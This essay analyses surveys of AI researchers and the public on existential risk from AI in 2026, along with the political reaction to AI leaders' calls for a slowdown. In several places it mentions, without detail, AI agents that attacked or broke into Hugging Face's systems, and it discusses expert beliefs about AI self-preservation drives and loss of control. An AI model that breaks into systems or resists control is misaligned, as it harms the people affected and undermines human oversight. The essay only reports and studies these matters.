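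President Trump was scornful at first, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Four days later, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The leaders' statements plainly led to this lawsuit, because they are what the subscribers are suing over. Amodei's essay had already warned that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and he had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law.

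On 29 September the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Amodei later wrote that it "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators, but he did not claim credit. OpenAI had also promised to admit evaluators, so officials could have taken the idea from either company, from METR or from banking. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. No public evidence links the task force to anything Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei wrote.

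The timing makes some influence plausible, since Trump went from "hoax" to an accord in fifteen days, but his administration had been intervening before any of them spoke up. In June, according to The Next Web, it used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. In his essay that month, Amodei also thanked the administration for an executive order that gave the government a greater role in AI. Officials also had to consider the attack on Hugging Face and a September summit with China that had AI incidents on its agenda. Any of these could have led to an accord even if no one had resigned.

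Trump's view had shifted only partly by the end of the year. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Amodei called for binding laws in his second essay on pacing, published that month. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

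## What AI researchers believe, and whether reading changes it

Evan Hubinger, speaking for himself, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. He works on the problem full time. Panels of experts have mostly given lower figures, but their answers depend heavily on how the pollsters worded the question.

### The newest panels

The most recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They were to assume either slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which AI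 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts could agree completely about how dangerous powerful AI would be and still give different estimates of the risk by 2100. One who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance and otherwise expected slow progress would say 4 per cent, while one who was sure of rapid progress would say 10 per cent. So part of the disagreement about danger is a disagreement about how fast AI will progress, the same disagreement that divides *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. The question also counts only deaths, so it excludes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

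LEAP's experts may be underestimating how fast AI is advancing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is a reason to give the table's second row more weight than the panel's members probably did, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

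AI progress would be most likely to speed up if AI took over AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found by searching for papers on self-improving AI, so worry is probably less common in the field as a whole.

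Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher estimates than LEAP in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and between rounds showed them one another's answers and reasons and let them revise their own. The experts gave misaligned AI about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions, and 9 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic ones.

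Most of the difference probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, while LEAP set it at roughly 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried. Each expert rated only risks in their own area. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 27 per cent, and misalignment was not in the top five.

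### Before and after ChatGPT

The largest surveys are older, but they offer a rough test of whether the warnings of 2023 changed researchers' minds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and Hinton's departure from Google all came between the two surveys. Everyone they contacted had recently published at a leading AI conference or, for the 2023 survey, in a leading journal. They were a much broader group than Müller and Bostrom had polled a decade earlier.

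Grace and colleagues used different wordings to ask how likely various things were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They assigned the wordings at random, and nobody answered more than one.

| Possible cause | 2022: people | Median | Mean | 2023: people | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
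| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The medians didn't change, and the means barely changed. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a rise or fall of about 4 points in the true mean, but not a large shift towards Hinton's view. On a separate question about the long-run effects of AI, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

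Researchers did change their minds about timing. In 2022 they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. That date had moved by only one year since 2016, but a year later it was 2047. This looks like a response to the new models, since someone persuaded by the extinction statement would have had no reason to change a date. Hinton's change of mind was also mostly about timing, but his colleagues did not become more afraid when they revised their dates.

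### Why asking about control gives a higher number

In both years in the table, the people whom Grace and colleagues asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about extinction through AI in general. This is puzzling because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general.

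The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2. The medians make the gap look bigger than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers. A group's median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once slightly more than half of its members answer 10 per cent or more, as 51 per cent of the group asked about control did.

Naming a cause may make an outcome easier to imagine, and so seem more likely. A related error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Alternatively, some respondents may have assumed that people would be unable to control AI and estimated only what would follow. In either case, a pollster can double the headline figure by mentioning control, even if respondents' beliefs stay the same.

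Estimates of dates are just as sensitive to the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task*, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2047, but it was 2116 when they asked about every *occupation*.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. If people from that movement were more likely to reply, the results would overstate researchers' concern. Grace's *FAQ* answers this well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced machines, and so are unlikely to have replied out of fear of AI, also gave a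 median estimate of 5 per cent.

It is unclear what people mean by 5 per cent when they have hardly thought about the question. Grace notes that in another study, people gave answers almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". A change that large would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny number would have written 0 or 1 per cent, and that only one study has found an effect that extreme. That is reasonable, but the figure is still better evidence that researchers don't rule out a catastrophe than that they have worked out its probability. Grace also admits that some of them may have been thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction.

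In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported answers to the same question from 241 language models made by 33 developers. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Language models learn from what people have written, probably including these surveys and much of the writing that warns about AI, so their answers are not an independent estimate.

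### Five per cent, but worried about something else

A survey from University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all this. Karanam reports the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk and 4.0 per cent alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9 and misinformation at 8.8.

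The researchers almost certainly answered the survey before they could read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Karanam doesn't give the survey's dates, but describes spending the summer reading the answers, and published the results a month after the book came out.

Both surveys can be right. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ever causing human extinction and a 90 per cent chance of helping criminals defraud millions of people within five years. She would give AI Impacts the median answer on extinction, but tell UCL that misuse worries her most, because it is nearer and much more likely. If every researcher were like her, AI Impacts would still report a median of 5 per cent, and UCL would find nobody who named extinction.

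Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 1 per cent might still worry about it most, because it would be so much worse than fraud. UCL's question measures what is on researchers' minds, which matters for the distraction criticism, but it can't show that they consider extinction unlikely. Etzioni made a similar mistake in 2016, when he asked researchers about dates and concluded that they saw no threat.

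The way Karanam sorted the answers also makes worries about control look rarer, because it splits them among three categories: existential risk, alignment and control, and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent). The percentages for all the categories add up to about 137, so some answers must have gone into more than one, and the share in at least one of these three could be anywhere from 4 to 8.4 per cent. At the upper figure, worries about control would rank above jobs, at 7.1 per cent, and close to misinformation. Response rates are also a concern, since Grace reports that only 4 per cent of the researchers UCL contacted replied, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts in 2023.

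### Tools, agents and unfamiliar words

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts which arguments they accepted. Their answers fell into two loose clusters. Experts with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Samuel and Wiener had disagreed along similar lines in 1960.

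These are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which means one belief could account for as little as 6 per cent or so of the variation in the other. Many people also held views from both sides. Seventy-seven per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

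Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. Familiarity is still strikingly low for an idea that Bostrom, Russell and Hinton all rely on.

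Experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. For example, 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

But researchers could also be unfamiliar with these terms because they doubt the danger. A researcher who thinks the danger is science fiction has little reason to read about it, and one who already fears it may go into safety research and learn the vocabulary there. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded Field's study. Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced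 AI, although most of them didn't know the name for the argument.

In Grace's larger sample, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is a further reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains much, because if it did, the first group's estimates should have been clearly lower.

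### An experiment with four readings

Field also tested the effect of reading in the same survey. Each expert rated nine statements, read a short excerpt that took less than five minutes, and rated the statements again. The survey software chose one of four texts at random:

- *Myths and Moonshine*, in which Russell summarises the alignment problem
- *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy's essay from 2000, which is mostly about other technologies
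- *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the control

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, though the differences between texts were not significant either. One expert, apparently responding to Aschenbrenner, complained of thinking "where you extrapolate Moore's law" until computers match the brain. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

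The experiment was too small to support Field's view that the ratings changed little because experts have firm worldviews and resist changing them. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If the changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.75 points on the five-point scale, Field would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it was at least 0.63 points, which is a lot to expect from five minutes' reading. The headlines about extinction that Hoes and Gilardi showed to the public moved one rating by 0.28 points. To have the same chance of detecting an effect that small, Field would have needed about 113 people for each text.

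Selection is also a problem. About 10 per cent of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those who gave up before the end may have had the least patience for the subject. Random assignment makes the four groups comparable with one another, but it doesn't make them representative of AI researchers. Some participants had probably met Russell's argument years earlier and so had little to learn from his excerpt. The same may be true of the self-described experts whom Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard.

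Russell's lead fits what Vael Gates had found using a different method. In March 2022, according to Field, Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented them with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. These researchers preferred texts written for people in machine learning. The texts were usually by other machine learning researchers, and were more technical and less philosophical. Such texts may persuade researchers better, or researchers may simply enjoy reading work that resembles their own, without changing their opinions.

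Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, describes a difference in method that may explain this preference. Engineers tend to start from faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Philosophers are more willing to reason about very advanced systems that nobody has built, and to use thought experiments that today's technology makes implausible. Bostrom's paperclip machine is an example of the philosophers' approach. If Steinhardt is right, METR's report on the agents that attacked Hugging Face may do more to convince engineers than *Superintelligence* did.

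Some people who accept the danger have made the same complaint about their own side. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their movement had made. Common answers included relying too much on theory and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but nobody from MIRI was available to reply.

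### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war and other dangers. Hadshar describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate predictions. At the start, the experts were considerably more worried about AI than the superforecasters, and according to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, the gap remained after four months.

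To look more closely at the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute chose people who strongly disagreed, so the gap is much wider than it would be between two typical researchers.

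Such a gap can survive even if everyone listens carefully. Suppose both groups see new evidence and agree that it is five times as likely to appear in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. By Bayes' rule, each group should multiply its odds by five. The worried group's estimate then rises from 20 to about 56 per cent, while the sceptics' rises from 0.12 to about 0.6 per cent. The sceptics have updated correctly, but they would seem to an observer to have hardly moved. For their estimate to rise from 0.12 to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe.

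Neither side has a better forecasting record that could give the other a reason to defer to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

LEAP also asked the same people one question twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* came out in between. Respondents forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, so the question measured how powerful they expected AI to be rather than how much they feared it. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15 per cent raised it by more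 than that and 11 per cent lowered it by more than that. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

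## What the public believes, and where its views come from

The warnings of 2023 didn't change AI researchers' median estimate of the danger, and they don't seem to have made the American public more worried either. That April, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. YouGov has kept asking, so we can compare the answers given before and after later warnings.

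### The same question since 2023

YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) repeated the question with smaller samples, and MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported the result for late 2024.

| Poll | People | Very or somewhat concerned | Well-known warnings since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | (The pause letter had just come out) |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Hinton's interviews, Bengio's essays, the extinction statement |
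| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | *Situational Awareness* |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | *AI 2027* |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the superintelligence statement, Amodei's first essay |

A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of around 4 points, so a difference between two such polls is unlikely to be chance only if it is at least 5 or 6 points. By that standard, concern did fall in 2024 and recover in 2025. The last rise, from 43 to 45 per cent, may be due to chance, although Yudkowsky and Soares were promoting their book during that period.

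The one clear rise in fear of extinction came around the time of *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025. The figure was 37 per cent in March and 43 per cent by the end of June. But Americans also became more negative about AI in general over the same months. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes (fake video and audio of real people) rose from 58 to 63 per cent, and the share very concerned about people meeting face to face less often rose from 41 to 46 per cent. A scenario about a rogue AI doesn't explain the increased concern about face-to-face contact. Whatever made Americans more negative about AI in general probably also accounts for most of the rise in fear of extinction.

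A flat average doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect. Concern might have fallen further without them, as it did in 2024. A book can also change many people's minds without showing up in a poll. Suppose one American adult in a hundred read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of those readers went from unconcerned to concerned. More than a million people would have changed their minds, but the national figure would rise by only half a percentage point. The polls also can't show the effect of ChatGPT or the pause letter, because both came before the first poll.

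The question's wording stayed the same, but the questions before it changed. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions. In 2026 it came after more than two dozen others, including some about deepfakes, surveillance and weapons, which may have made respondents more anxious.

Concern has also split along political lines, which the average doesn't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. By September 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were. If the arguments alone had caused the change, they should have moved some conservatives too. It seems likelier that many people based their view of AI partly on their view of the politicians and businessmen promoting it, though these figures aren't enough to establish that.

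### Before and after September 2026

The September warnings are the best chance to look for a sudden effect on public opinion, because Coxon's post reached so many people so quickly. Several pollsters asked questions that month, but few had asked the same ones shortly before.

In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A 3-point rise could easily be chance unless each poll questioned about 2,000 people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, down from 55 per cent in March (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

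So the warnings hardly changed what Americans thought of AI in general. They might still have changed what people thought about extinction, since a person can think a future AI may kill everyone and still find today's chatbots useful. There were no recent earlier figures to compare with the September polls on this question. Quinnipiac found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival".

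Public First polled 2,064 adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September, just after Amodei called for a slowdown. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. "Almost certain that it *could*" is a weaker claim than "almost certain that it *will*", so the 17 per cent is not directly comparable with researchers' median of 5 per cent. Online polls can also exaggerate extreme opinions. Roser left out polls that let anyone sign up, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to randomly recruited people, 3 per cent agreed. YouGov's panel is also open to anyone, which is a reason to trust changes in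 its results over time more than their levels.

In *Politico*'s poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, and 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public was by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying". That goes too far, because people can think Amodei is sincere but wrong. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some people evidently distrust these executives yet believe their warnings are sincere.

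*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. By October, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Agreement on control is easy, since almost nobody favours losing it, and about as many people rated protecting workers as equally important.

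### Important, likely or urgent

In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the extinction statement. YouGov put concern about extinction that year at 46 and 43 per cent. These results are compatible, because someone can want the world to guard against a disaster without expecting it to happen.

Small differences in wording also matter. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in September 2026 is 28 points above YouGov's 45 per cent that spring. The summer's break-ins and the September warnings may explain part of the gap, but the polls also asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, a much lower bar than ending the human race. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18 per cent did, while only about 2 per cent gave Quinnipiac no answer. Among YouGov respondents who gave a definite answer, about 55 per cent were concerned, so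 the "not sure" option alone could account for about 10 of the 28 points.

Even "concerned" is ambiguous, since it can mean that people think extinction is likely or only that it would be terrible. In a separate poll, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone worried about AI should also have been worried about this. That figure is so close to the one for AI that many of the answers may reflect a general unease about technology, which people could feel without having encountered any argument about AI.

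A poll's result can depend on which answers it offers. In *Politico*'s poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Many of the people who chose a pause in *Politico*'s poll would probably have accepted a slowdown if that had been an option.

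Roser shows the same thing for general attitudes. In June 2026 Pew found 52 per cent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent in the middle. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 42 per cent said AI was good for society and 57 per cent said it was bad. The share with a favourable view was 9 or 42 per cent, depending on the question. It is safe to conclude that more people are negative than positive, because every poll in Roser's comparison found this.

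Fewer people think extinction is likely than say they are concerned about it, and very few base their vote on it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and named AI.

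So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else, which is almost no difference. Jain's title is too harsh, though. A voter who can name only two issues may choose rent and hospital bills because they are due this month, or may doubt that any candidate would do much about AI. People may also say "likely" in a poll without having thought hard about what it would mean. Whatever the reason, a politician reading these numbers would conclude that the warnings have a large audience but that few votes depend on them.

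### Losing control without dying

YouGov's spring 2026 poll also asked about other effects AI might have. Each respondent rated 10 of 15 possible effects, and then everyone answered the question about extinction.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
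| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

The second row is the closest to a gradual loss of control. Three times as many Americans were very concerned about this as about extinction, although writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky have mostly described a sudden and deadly loss of control. Respondents may, however, have had something much smaller in mind, such as a bank using software to refuse a loan.

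When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents harming it on their own.

Open questions produce similar answers. In 2026 YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to people in Britain and the United States. In Britain, 32 per cent brought up misuse and online harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26 per cent brought up ethics and fairness. In the United States, 32 per cent discussed whether AI companies behave responsibly. People who dislike AI may have been less willing to be interviewed by one, so the interviews probably understate how worried the public is.

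Worry is common in Britain too. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April and found that 41 per cent were afraid of AI and only 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. People in poorer countries have been more hopeful, at least in the past. Kelley and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries in 2021. Americans, Canadians and Australians mostly called AI worrying and futuristic, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises that survey and other research on public attitudes.

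### The public and the experts

Brauner and colleagues surveyed about 1,100 members of the public in Germany about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from a set of 71, which ranged from AI raising living standards to AI regarding humans as a threat. Respondents judged how likely each statement was to come true, how risky and how useful it would be, and whether it was good or bad overall.

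A statement's average ratings for risk and benefit explained 96 per cent of the variation in how good or bad people thought it was. Benefit counted for somewhat more than risk, with standardised weights of 0.71 and −0.50. How likely people thought a development was had no significant relation to their overall judgement of it. Much of the argument among researchers is about likelihood and dates, so it may have little effect on whether the public approves of AI. However, the result compares averages for statements, so it can't show how one person would react to learning that a danger was close.

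The same team then put the statements to 119 academic AI experts (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). The experts thought the developments more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. So academic experts are on average more relaxed about AI than the public, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the public simply needs to hear more from experts. The experts the public hears about, however, are the ones with something alarming to say.

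Members of the public who know more about AI seem to be more worried that it could cause human extinction. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36 per cent overall. Respondents rated their own knowledge, though, and some of it may have come from reading warnings of extinction.

### Jobs and everyday use

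Fear of losing one's own job doesn't explain the changes in concern about extinction. YouGov found that 35 per cent of American workers were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI in July 2023, 34 per cent in August 2024, 35 per cent in June 2025 and 36 per cent in spring 2026. Over the same period, concern about extinction fell and recovered.

Americans became more pessimistic about other people's job prospects. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which used the same wording both times. That 14-point rise is larger than any change in YouGov's extinction series. If people's overall opinion of AI affects how they answer a question about extinction, news of job losses could have raised the extinction figure more than any book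 about extinction did.

People who use AI like it more. In June 2025, 51 per cent of Americans who used it at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27 per cent expected a negative one. Among all Americans, 47 per cent expected a negative effect. About a third were weekly users, so the figure for everyone else must have been about 56 per cent. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. The trend favours the second explanation, because weekly use rose from 32 to 37 per cent by spring 2026 while the share expecting a negative effect fell only from 47 to 46 per cent.

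Use of AI also varies with politics. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71 per cent against 61 per cent), but less likely to use it regularly (18 per cent against 28 per cent). This fits liberals' greater fear of extinction, but they may have stopped using AI because they distrusted it, or come to distrust it after trying it.

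### News, films and a real break-in

In spring 2023, nearly half of Americans were already concerned that AI might end the human race. No AI was yet publicly known to have broken into another company's systems, so they can't have got the idea from incidents of that kind. In a 2019 article cited by Brauner and colleagues, Neri and Cozman argued that public awareness of existential risk from AI may owe more to what experts say than to anything that has happened. If so, researchers' writing is very important even for people who have never read it, because reporters pass it on.

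Research on news coverage gives this some support. Fast and Horvitz (2017) analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI and found that coverage was generally more positive than negative, but that worries about losing control of AI had become more common towards the end of that period. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) compared newspaper headlines about AI from before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found that they became more frequent and more negative. As Brauner and colleagues describe them, both studies measured what newspapers printed, not what readers came to believe. Sanguinetti and Palomo also attribute the change to the launch of ChatGPT, though some of the more negative headlines may have been about people such as Hinton.

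Fiction portrayed AI to the public long before researchers began writing about it for a general audience. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) tested four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI on people in Britain, most of the stories caused more worry than hope. A quarter of the participants thought of AI mainly as robots. People who picture a robot when a pollster mentions AI and extinction may be basing their answers on films like *The Terminator*.

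Fiction, warnings and a real incident all featured in focus groups that the consultancy Engagious ran in the summer of 2026 to find a message that would build support for AI safety rules. Separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women listened to scripts and turned a dial to show their reactions. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

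For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that the earlier groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible, and Engagious describes the effect as "sizable". Participants began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but the new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so this isn't good evidence that they would have thought of them on their own.

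The comparison suggests that a concrete incident persuades more people than a famous name does. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, gave no figures for the size of the effect, and changed other parts of the script too. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which worked much better. The attack had also become bigger news by August. And the executives were a poor test of researchers' writing, since Hinton or Bengio, who have no AI company to promote, might have done better with conservatives.

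None of this shows how long a change of mind lasts. Hoes and Gilardi, Kestin and Soares, and the organisers of the Munk Debate all measured opinions soon after people had read or listened, and Engagious reports no follow-up either.

In the first round, Engagious's participants supported all six policies it described, including a compulsory off switch and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to the specific rules, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently.
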